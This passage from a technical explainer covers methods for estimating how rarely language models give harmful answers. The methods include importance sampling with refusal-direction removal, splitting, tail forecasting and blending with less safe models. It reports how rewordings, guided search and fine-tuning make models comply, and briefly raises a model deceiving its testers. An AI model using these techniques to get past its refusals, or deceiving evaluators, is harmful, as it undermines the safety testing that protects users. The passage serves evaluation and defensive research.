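| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | 4 in a trillion | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 11% |

With this spread of risks across prompts, each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the share of prompts that have never failed. A tester who sees this pattern can estimate how many more prompts would fail with further sampling. The same pattern appeared in experiments that randomly varied each prompt. Rewording adds to the spread because it can change a prompt's query risk.

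Such an estimate makes it possible to compare plain sampling and guided search at equal computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain sampling produced a harmful answer to 46% of requests within 50 tries and to 65% within 1,000. Gradient-guided search followed by 50 samples reached 84%, but the search took 250 steps, each using about as much computation as 92 samples, or roughly 23,000 samples in total. If the two plain-sampling results lie on a power law, 23,000 plain samples would reach about 79%. This forecast rests on only two points, but it suggests that most of the search's apparent advantage came from using more computation.

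The curve will flatten if some prompts never fail, no matter how many times the tester repeats them. It can also keep rising without more real failures, because a judge's false alarms accumulate with the number of tries.

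## Estimating the rate of a rare failure by importance sampling

Plain sampling needs many millions of outputs to measure the rate of a one-in-a-million failure, and guided search does not measure the rate. With importance sampling, the tester deliberately makes failures common, then corrects the estimated rate to account for that change.

### How the estimator works

Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal produces it. Let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate μ is the total probability of all failures, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

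μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The second sum is the average of (p/q) × f over outputs drawn from the proposal. To estimate μ, the tester can draw n outputs from the proposal, give each failure the weight w = p/q and every other output a weight of zero, and divide the sum of the weights by n. The expected value of this estimate is μ for any n, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the tested model can.

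For a language model, p(x) and q(x) are products of next-token probabilities, so the tester can calculate both by running the two models on the finished output. Small differences per token compound, so a proposal that makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely makes the whole output about 14,000 times as likely.

The ideal proposal is the tested model's distribution restricted to failures, q(x) = p(x) f(x)/μ. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single output would give μ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but a good proposal approximates it. It often produces failures, and it produces the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as the tested model.

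Because the estimate is right on average, its only error is the variation from one run to the next. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split this variance into two parts:

Var(estimate)/μ² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and χ² measures how much its mix of failures differs from the tested model's mix. The first part shrinks as the proposal fails more often. The second part is zero if the two mixes match, but it can be very large if the proposal rarely produces a kind of failure that is common in the tested model.

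Suppose a chat model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 10 times in a million. In one of those ten cases it complies openly, and in the other nine it refuses first and then complies. The table shows what a tester would typically get from 1,000 outputs of the model itself and of three proposals. The last column is the standard error the tester would calculate from the results, as a share of the estimate.

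| Source of the outputs | Complies openly | Refuses, then complies | Typical estimate | Calculated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 1 in a million | 9 in a million | 0 | – |
| Balanced proposal | 2% | 18% | 10 in a million | 6% |
| Lopsided proposal | 18% | 2% | 10 in a million | 20% |
| Narrow proposal | 20% | 9 in a million | 1 in a million | 6% |

The balanced proposal makes every harmful answer 20,000 times as likely, so each of the roughly 200 failures it produces has a weight of 1/20,000. Adding these weights and dividing by the 1,000 outputs sampled gives the right rate, 10 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 25 million outputs to be as precise, and 1,000 plain outputs would contain no failures 99% of the time. The lopsided proposal produces failures just as often, but about 20 of its 200 failures contribute 90% of the estimate, so its error is three times as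 large as the balanced proposal's.

### How an estimate can look precise and be far too low

The narrow proposal is the dangerous one. It complies openly 20% of the time but is no more likely than the tested model to refuse first and then comply. In 99% of runs, the tester sees about 200 failures, all of them open compliance with the same weight, and reports a rate of 1 in a million with an error of 6%, when the true rate is ten times as high.

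The estimator is still unbiased, meaning its estimates average to the true rate over many runs, but a tester usually has only one run. In about 1% of runs, the proposal produces one answer that refuses first and then complies. That answer has a weight of 1, which raises the estimate to about 1,000 in a million, 100 times the true rate. A tester who gets this answer might discard it as an outlier and so lose the only evidence of the more common kind of failure.

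A low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², calculated over the failures, is a standard warning sign and good evidence of a problem. The effective sample size equals the number of failures if all the weights are the same, and it falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to dominate. It is about 200 for the balanced proposal and 25 for the lopsided one. But it is also 200 for the narrow proposal, because the calculation includes only failures that the tester has seen. As Yang and colleagues point out, it can stay high however badly the proposal undersamples an unseen kind of failure. A high value is therefore only weak evidence that there is no problem.

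Comparing estimates from different proposals is a better check. In the example, a second proposal that often refuses first and then complies would give an estimate of at least 9 in a million, and the disagreement would reveal the error. As with the volume estimates in weight space, the higher estimate is usually the better one, because large overestimates are rare. Agreement is weaker evidence if the tester built both proposals from the same examples, since both may miss the same failures. Plain sampling can also catch the error if the tester can draw enough outputs. A million plain outputs would contain about ten failures, rather than the one expected from the narrow proposal's estimate.

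In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) worked out how many samples an accurate estimate needs. If L is the average of log(weight/μ) over the failures that the tested model itself would produce, the tester needs roughly e^L samples, with some allowance for how much the logarithms vary. Chatterjee and Diaconis used logarithms instead of the variance because a few enormous weights that almost never occur can inflate the variance far beyond the error a tester is likely to see.

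In the example, e^L is 5 for the balanced proposal, 29 for the lopsided one and about 30,000 for the narrow one, compared with 100,000 for plain sampling. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper condition: the number of samples must be much larger than w/μ for a typical failure of the tested model. For the narrow proposal, w/μ is 100,000 for nine failures in ten, so it needs about as many samples as plain sampling does. The 30,000 figure is too low because the failures that are easy to produce pull the average down.

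A tester can't use either result to certify an estimate, because both depend on the model's real failures, including kinds the tester has never seen. The results are more useful for explaining why 1,000 samples can be enough with one proposal and far too few with another.

### Estimating how often random inputs produce a given token

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on failures whose true rates they could measure. An input counted as a failure if it made a particular token the model's most probable next one. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and drew inputs from eight artificial distributions that pick each token independently, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words in random order. They chose target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured those rates with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could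 then use only about 65,000 inputs, too few for plain sampling to work.

Two of the methods used importance sampling:

- Independent token gradient importance sampling uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's score. It then draws the more helpful tokens more often. It still draws each position independently, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination, such as two tokens having to match.
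- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling uses the target's score on the whole input. It makes an input more likely by a factor of e^(score/T), where T sets how strongly the score counts. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it proposes changing one token, with the help of a gradient, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in the right proportions.

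The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or scores on ordinary inputs and calculates how often it would produce the target:

- Quadratic logit decomposition splits each final activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, which turns 65,000 activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This works well if the two parts are independent and matter about equally.
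- Gaussian logit difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score of any other token.

The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from the average squared errors in the logarithms of the estimates.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
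| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Independent token gradient | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still typically wrong by a factor of four to seven. The errors would probably be larger in real use, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens, and a tester who needs these methods wouldn't have those rates. Metropolis–Hastings overtook the simpler method on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

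With more samples, the accuracy of quadratic logit decomposition levelled off below that of importance sampling, because the two parts of the activation are not really independent. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation despite its weaker results, because it could work where no search can. Suppose a model outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. No search will find an input that gives a chosen code, but we can estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random.

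The setting is also much simpler than real use. The tokens in real prompts are not independent, and if a single token were dangerous, a developer could block it. The failures that worry developers usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

### Estimating the risk of a single query

Angell and colleagues instead studied whole answers, estimating the query risk of a fixed prompt. For each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, they first sampled 10,000 answers from each of five chat models, without any attack prompts. A judge model trained for that benchmark scored the answers. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. In a greedy answer, the model always picks the most probable token.

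| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge's false alarms accumulate with the number of samples, so an error rate of one in 10,000 could produce figures like these. The judge can't have made errors that often on every model, because for 82% of the requests it flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers. It may still have made errors more often on models whose refusals are harder to recognise.

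To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues built the proposal from the tested model itself. They removed part of the refusal direction from its activations, which made it comply more often. Removing more of the direction produced more harmful answers, but also made the proposal less like the tested model and the weights more uneven. They used two techniques to limit this:

- Mixing averages the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models. If the original model's share is α, no token's ratio p/q can exceed 1/α.
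- Switching lets the steered model write the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. Every later token then has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the variation in the weights.

Mixing the two models token by token only loosely limits an answer's weight, because the ratios for each token multiply. With α = 0.5, the weight of a 100-token answer could in theory exceed 10³⁰. A tester could instead choose one of the two models at random, with equal probability, to write each whole answer, and calculate q as the average of the two models' probabilities for that answer. No weight can then exceed 2. This protects against a proposal that makes some failures rarer. Beh and colleagues proved that such a proposal can do worse than plain sampling. Choosing between the models this way does not reveal a failure that both rarely produce.

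The tester still has to choose how much of the refusal direction to remove, how much to mix and when to switch. Angell and colleagues generated answers with many random settings, weighted the harmful ones to represent the original model's harmful answers, and chose the setting that made those answers most probable. They did this on 10% of the requests and used the resulting proposal for all of them. A kind of harmful answer that never came up under the random settings could not influence the choice, so the method can produce a narrow proposal.

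For most requests, estimates from 1,000 answers sampled from the proposal were close to those from 10,000 answers drawn by plain sampling. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. It also worked for two failures on harmless prompts, flattering the user and inventing facts, with proposals that used steering vectors for those traits. Its advantage over plain sampling was largest where the failure was rarest.

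The comparison on harmful requests included only those for which plain sampling produced at least one harmful answer, so it supports the method for rates down to about one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Plain sampling can't check a rate that low, and the narrow proposal shows how such an estimate could be much too low.

### How much rewording changes the risk

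Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For many requests, the estimated risk changed by several orders of magnitude. One request for ways to spread xenophobia had an estimated risk of about one in 8 million on Llama 3.1 8B, but its riskiest rewording had a risk of 28%.

Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to favour overestimates, so the researchers checked with fresh plain samples on 100 requests. When they sampled each original request 100 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of them. With the riskiest rewordings, this rose to 61%. The share rose from 5% to 31% on Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% on Qwen. The effect is therefore real, although some rewordings lost some of the original meaning. In one, a user who had wanted to trick a shop into a refund instead asked for help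 to proceed legally.

So a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of the request in general. To predict the risk of new prompts, Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

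The method needs access to the model's weights, and any errors by the judge carry over into the estimates. The experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering. To test longer conversations, a tester would also need a model of how users reply.

### Training a proposal for much rarer failures

Angell and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers to build and tune their proposals, and such examples are hard to get when failures are very rare. Yang and colleagues instead trained the proposal by changing the model's weights, using a substitute score that rises as the model gets closer to failing, even if no output has failed yet. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete a database, the score could be the probability that it issues the delete command.

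The training also penalised the proposal for moving away from the original model. When the penalty was too small, the proposal concentrated on a few easy ways to fail and the estimates were far too low, but the proposal hardly failed at all if the penalty was too large. Yang and colleagues therefore raised the penalty automatically whenever the effective sample size fell below a target.

Checking the results required events with known rates, so the experiments measured how often a model would use a particular token in its next 10 to 50 tokens. The token's true rate is the sum of the probabilities the model gives it at each step until it first appears, averaged over many outputs. This method works even if the token never appears in those outputs.

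For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training the proposal took another 38,400 outputs, but importance sampling still used about 950 times less compute in total. Proposals that only added a fixed vector to the activations were less accurate, which suggests that one steering vector is often too simple to cover all the ways an event can happen.

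For more common events, training took more computation than the method saved. When the event was three words appearing in order at a rate of one in 390, the method took about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. At one in 10,000 it still took more than twice as much, and at one in 33,000 it took slightly less. The method also saved less computation when the three words could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover more ways of producing the event.

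These tests gave the method an unusually good substitute score, since the probability of a token is an obvious guide to whether the token will appear. For harmful behaviour, a tester would have to design a score that is high for every kind of failure. Scoring some harmless outputs highly as well only wastes samples, but a low score for one kind of failure can lead to a narrow proposal, which the penalty cannot correct.

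### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian once in a million runs. The tester scores each run by how close the car came to the pedestrian and proceeds as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and keep the closest 10%.
2. Make small random changes to the scenarios that remain, keeping only changes that stay within the same distance, until there are 1,000 again.
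3. Keep the closest 10% of these, and repeat until at least 10% of the runs end in a collision.
4. Multiply the share of collisions in the last group by 0.1 for each earlier stage.

In this example the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after about 6,000 runs. If the runs at each stage were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it. The real error is larger because the altered scenarios resemble the ones they came from.

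Au and Beck introduced a version of this method, called subset simulation, in 2001 to estimate how often engineering systems fail. Webb and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to image classifiers in 2019, as Wu and Hilton note. The method suits classifiers because their scores show how close an image is to being mislabeled.

Testers can also apply importance sampling directly to a control system if they can predict which starting conditions are risky. Uesato and colleagues got their 34-fold saving in estimating the simulated humanoid's fall rate by drawing risky starting poses more often and reweighting the falls. When the outcome also depends on chance after the start, the best proposal draws each starting condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its risk. The proposal should still include low-risk conditions, because many of them together can account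 for a large part of the total failure rate.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used subset simulation on 12 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because small random changes are easy to make to a list of numbers but not to a prompt, they drew a short list of random numbers and turned it into a prompt by a fixed rule, using the token vectors of a separate model. The failures were answers that were far too long or repetitive, which are easy to score by degree. The method needed only the models' answers, as few as 200. The estimated failure rates depend heavily on which separate model supplies the token vectors, so they can be used to compare models on the same artificial prompts but not to estimate how often users will see these failures.

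In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and varied the answer. Their Markov chain cuts the current answer at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new answer according to its score. They ran chains that favoured high scores to different degrees, then weighted and combined the results to estimate how often each score occurs in ordinary use.

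They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories and estimated how often it writes text that is very hard to read. The method used about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, but it estimated rates orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could reach. Some of the lowest estimates changed substantially when the chains ran for twice as long, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. The chains also produced examples of the extreme cases, including a story in which the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

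A chain that changes one answer gradually can have trouble moving between unrelated ways to fail, and splitting has the same weakness. If most of the simulated car's collisions came from a sudden brake failure, small changes to near misses might never produce a brake failure. Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' method on their own token events, giving it 38% more computation than their method used. It estimated moderately common events accurately but never produced any event with a rate below about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but Dorman and colleagues also warn that when a failure is simply present or absent, testers need a smoother score that rises as the failure gets closer.

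## Forecasting rare failures from more common ones

Importance sampling works only if the proposal produces the failure often enough to be counted. Forecasting starts from something easier to measure, such as how close prompts come to causing a failure or how often a less safe model fails, and extends the trend to the rare case. This can take far fewer rollouts than plain sampling, but it assumes the trend continues.

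### Extending the trend in the riskiest prompts

A model can refuse every prompt in a test and still come closer to failing on some than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure the query risk p of each of m test prompts.
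2. Convert each risk to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Roughly k in every m prompts score at least as high as the kth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(k/m) = aψ + b.
5. Assume that the riskiest of n new prompts will reach the score that one prompt in n reaches. Replace k/m with 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert back to a risk with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

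In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured risk without sampling, by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest has a query risk of one in a million and the tenth riskiest has one in 100 million, with the other eight on a straight line between them. Then a is −8.0 and b is −27.9, which gives these forecasts:

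| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest | Query risk of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent of the risk by 0.75, so 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁴·⁵ and then about 10⁻³·⁴. The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the tenth riskiest prompt had a risk of 1 in 10 million instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 26,000.

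The same line gives the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once. For 100,000 prompts in this example, this risk is about 0.2%, roughly four times the risk of the worst prompt alone.

Extreme-value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under broad conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three kinds of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the steady fall in a language model's prediction error during training, which doesn't prove that it fits. If the scores follow one of the other two kinds, the line will bend and the forecast will be too high or too low.

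### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts. For worst-query risk, they checked the forecasts against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the prompts in the small set, not just the ten riskiest. The table shows the average error as a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

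| Forecast | Straight-line fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk (the risk of the worst prompt) | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts with a risk above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

For worst-query risk, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that percentage covers the same forecasts as the table, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 but does not say which measure this refers to, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

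Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A tester who knew the exact risk level that one prompt in n reaches, and used it as the forecast, would still underestimate the worst of n prompts 63% of the time, because the set often contains a riskier prompt. The lower rate of 34% therefore suggests that the fitted lines usually ran too high.

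Jones and colleagues also found overestimates when they used the method to plan red-teaming, and longer forecasts overestimated by more. They predicted whether a cheap prompt writer or a better, more expensive one would find the riskier prompt on the same budget. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

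The probability that a model writes one particular sentence can be far lower than the probability that it gives a harmful answer of any kind. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts of the risk from the worst of up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. But these risks were large enough to measure by sampling, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of one-in-a-million failures.

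All of these forecasts assume that the prompts the model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals and users who find new uses for it both break this assumption. The longest forecasts covered 900 times as many prompts as the test, which is still far fewer than a widely used model receives.

The tail must also keep the shape it had in the test. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 has an unusual format that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect them. In the earlier example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be a worst-query risk of 1 in 2,400, although about five of those prompts would each have a risk of 50%.

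### Blending the tested model with a less safe one

Developers often have a version of a model that fails more often, for example from before its safety training. Logit-path extrapolation, a method from 2026, blends the two versions. Logits are the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. At each token, the blended model uses

blended logits = α × (tested model's logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logits).

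At α = 1 this is the tested model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, sampling ten rollouts at each step, until at least half of them fail.
2. Raise α again from there, sampling up to 100 rollouts at each step, and stop at the first step without a failure.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate against α.
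4. Extend the line to α = 1.

Suppose 40% of rollouts fail at α = 0.5 and 4% at α = 0.6. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each 0.1 increase in α, it will be 4 in a million at α = 1. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the measured rates. With 100 rollouts at α = 0.6, there is a 23% chance of seeing two failures or fewer instead of the expected four. Two failures would put the measured rate at 2%, and extrapolating from 40% and 2% in the same way gives about 1 in 8 million at α = 1, 32 times too low. Fitting more points reduces this error.

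The paper that introduced the method tested it on Qwen 3 4B, blended with a copy of the model that had its refusal direction removed. The test used 100,000 rollouts of the blended model for each of 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, and kept only the prompts on which the model had not complied in 100 rollouts. The method was as good as plain sampling at separating prompts on which the model complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those on which it never did, and it used up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

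This is evidence that the method can rank prompts by risk, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking would be the same. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to improve their proposal.

The straight line is an empirical finding. If the model's compliance depended on a single token, blending would change the logarithm of that token's odds by the same amount at every step. The odds of a rare failure are nearly equal to its probability, so the logarithm of the failure rate would also follow a straight line. But a harmful answer usually depends on many tokens, so the line need not be straight. The line must also flatten as the rate approaches 100%, so the fit leaves out high rates.

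Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked the estimated rates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. To make insecure code common, they shifted the fine-tuned model's logits back toward the original model's and then past them. They measured this shift in steps, each equal to the difference between the two models' logits.

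They chose how far to blend the models by measuring how much the blended model's outputs differed from the original's, which does not require judging the outputs. They then judged a single batch of 1,024 rollouts. One batch is enough to estimate both the failure rate and how it changes with further blending, because the two models' token probabilities can be used to calculate how quickly each failed output's log probability changes. Averaging this over the failures estimates the slope of the log failure rate.

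In one case, 124 of the 1,024 rollouts (12.1%) failed at a distance of 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. If the slope were 1.5 per step, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 12.1% × e^(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured by separate plain sampling, including rates below one in 10,000. The largest errors were one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. The evidence covers only one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

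For some coding tasks, the blended model rarely produced the kinds of insecure code that the fine-tuned model wrote. On one such task, importance sampling on the same batch gave a rate 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was only 31% too high. Extrapolation can succeed here because it assumes a trend for the total failure rate, including failures that the batch does not contain. But the unseen failures may not follow that trend, as in the case where the estimate was eight times too low.

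### Calculating the probability from the network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to calculate failure probabilities from a network's weights instead of by sampling its outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowing a network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and about 3 million samples are enough for a rough estimate, while seeing the catastrophe itself would take around 10¹⁸. This method depends on the conditions being independent. If two of them always occur together, the probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

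Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed a method for simple networks made only of feedforward layers. It works as follows:

1. Describe the inputs by their averages, variances and correlations, plus further statistics that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.
2. Use the first layer's weights to calculate how that layer changes these statistics.
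3. Repeat this for each later layer, then use the final statistics to calculate how often the output passes a threshold.

This method needs no sampled activations, unlike the activation-extrapolation methods that Wu and Hilton tested. The test networks had four hidden layers, 256 neurons per layer and random, untrained weights, and their inputs were random numbers from a bell curve. The rare event was a neuron's value exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples takes, the method had a typical error under 30% for probabilities near 2 in a million. With the same computation, plain sampling would almost always have found no events. The method remained better than the alternatives for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

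The method works less well on deeper networks. For estimating a network's average output, its best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

ARC also launched a public contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to estimate the average outputs of 32-layer networks rather than the probability of rare events. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a forum review of the published entries, reports that those based on sampling were more accurate than those that passed statistics from layer to layer. The leading entrants published nothing, so better calculations may exist.

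The method also relies on the network's weights being random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make statistics important that the method would leave out. ARC hopes to identify these statistics by tracking the network throughout training. If this works, developers could train a model to avoid a catastrophe that never appears in a sample.

Another objection is that the random inputs are nothing like real prompts. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain three-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 2 in 100 trillion random 20-token prompts contain it. If one real prompt in 10,000 contains the phrase, even the exact failure rate for random prompts would understate the real rate by a factor of more than five billion. An attacker who knows the phrase could include it in every prompt.

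A researcher at ARC acknowledged in June 2026 that the most important inputs look like plausible prompts for a future chat model, and that ARC had spent very little time on this problem. The proposed solution is to learn the input distribution from samples but still analyse the model through its weights. The argument is that training might produce a model that deceives its testers, whereas nothing has optimised the process that generates users' prompts to deceive them. The approach would not protect against attackers who choose their prompts deliberately, or against changes in how people use the model.

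### How to validate a forecast

A close fit to the test data is weak evidence for a forecast, because many curves can pass through the same points and separate further out. The tester should instead check the forecast at a larger scale:

1. Set aside a large sample that plays no part in the fit. For example, a tester with 100,000 prompts can make forecasts from several separate sets of 1,000 and compare each with the worst-query risk among prompts outside that set.
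2. Make the held-out sample large enough to contain failures. If the forecast is one in 100,000, a held-out sample of 10,000 rollouts will probably contain none, and its upper bound of 3/n is 30 times the forecast. Even five failures leave a 95% confidence interval from about a third to 2.3 times the measured rate.
3. Repeat the check at several distances. If the error grows from a factor of two at ten times the test's size to a factor of ten at 100 times, a forecast for a million times its size has little value.
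4. Compare the forecast with simpler methods that use the same budget, such as the highest risk seen in the test, a log-normal fit or plain sampling.
5. Report how often the forecasts were too low, and by how much, separately from the average error.
6. Use later prompts from real users as another held-out sample. Randomly splitting one set of prompts can't reveal how use will change.

Results from Reichherzer and colleagues show why average error is not enough. The table covers 12 failure rates in longer pieces of code. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the rate from plain sampling, and a scatter of 1 means all the ratios were the same.

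| Method | Typical error, as a factor | Average ratio to the measured rate | Scatter of the ratios, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line estimate from one batch | 1.39 | 1.21 | 2.36 |
| Importance sampling on the same batch | 1.30 | 0.78 | 6.25 |
| Importance sampling on a separately chosen batch | 1.42 | 0.52 | 4.10 |

The typical errors are almost equal, but the average ratios show that both kinds of importance sampling tended to underestimate the rates. Importance sampling on the same batch had the smallest typical error but the largest scatter, because it was accurate for most rates and badly wrong for a few. A tester who saw only the first column might choose it, even though it gave the largest underestimate of the three methods, a rate that was too low by a factor of 77.

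## How to divide a testing budget and check that the test works

Suppose a developer plans to release an open-weight chat model, which anyone will be able to download, and to offer it as a service that answers a million queries a day. The developer can run 100,000 test rollouts before deciding whether to go ahead. The table shows one way to divide them. The budget and results are illustrative, as are all figures below without a named source.

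| Purpose | Rollouts | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 50,000 | No failures, so at most 75 a day |
| Guided search | 15,000 | Two ways to cause the failure |
| Frequency of what the search found | 10,000 | 4 to 9 failures a day |
| Spread to similar prompts | 5,000 | One failure is wide, the other narrow |
| Check on models with planted failures | 20,000 | The search finds 6 of 10 |

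### State the failure and set a limit

In this example, a failure is an answer that tells someone to mix household products in a way that releases toxic gas. Ordinary users might get this advice when they ask how to remove mould, and an attacker might ask for it on purpose. Before testing, the developer writes down which answers count as failures and sets a limit of 10 failures a day, or one in 100,000 queries.

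This limit applies only to the service. People who download the weights can fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of its refusals. When deciding whether to publish the weights, the developer should therefore assume that refusals will disappear and test how much harm the model could do without them.

### Run a random baseline

The developer draws 50,000 prompts, samples one rollout from each and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 6 in 100,000, or 60 failures a day at a million prompts a day. To check the judge model, the developer adds 200 answers known to be dangerous to its queue. The judge flags 160 of them, so it misses about a fifth of failures, which raises the bound to 75 a day.

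Even if the whole budget had gone to the baseline, 100,000 clean rollouts and a perfect judge would still have given a bound of 30 failures a day. Reaching the limit of 10 would take 300,000 clean rollouts. Halving the baseline only doubles the bound, and it leaves 50,000 rollouts for methods that can find rarer failures.

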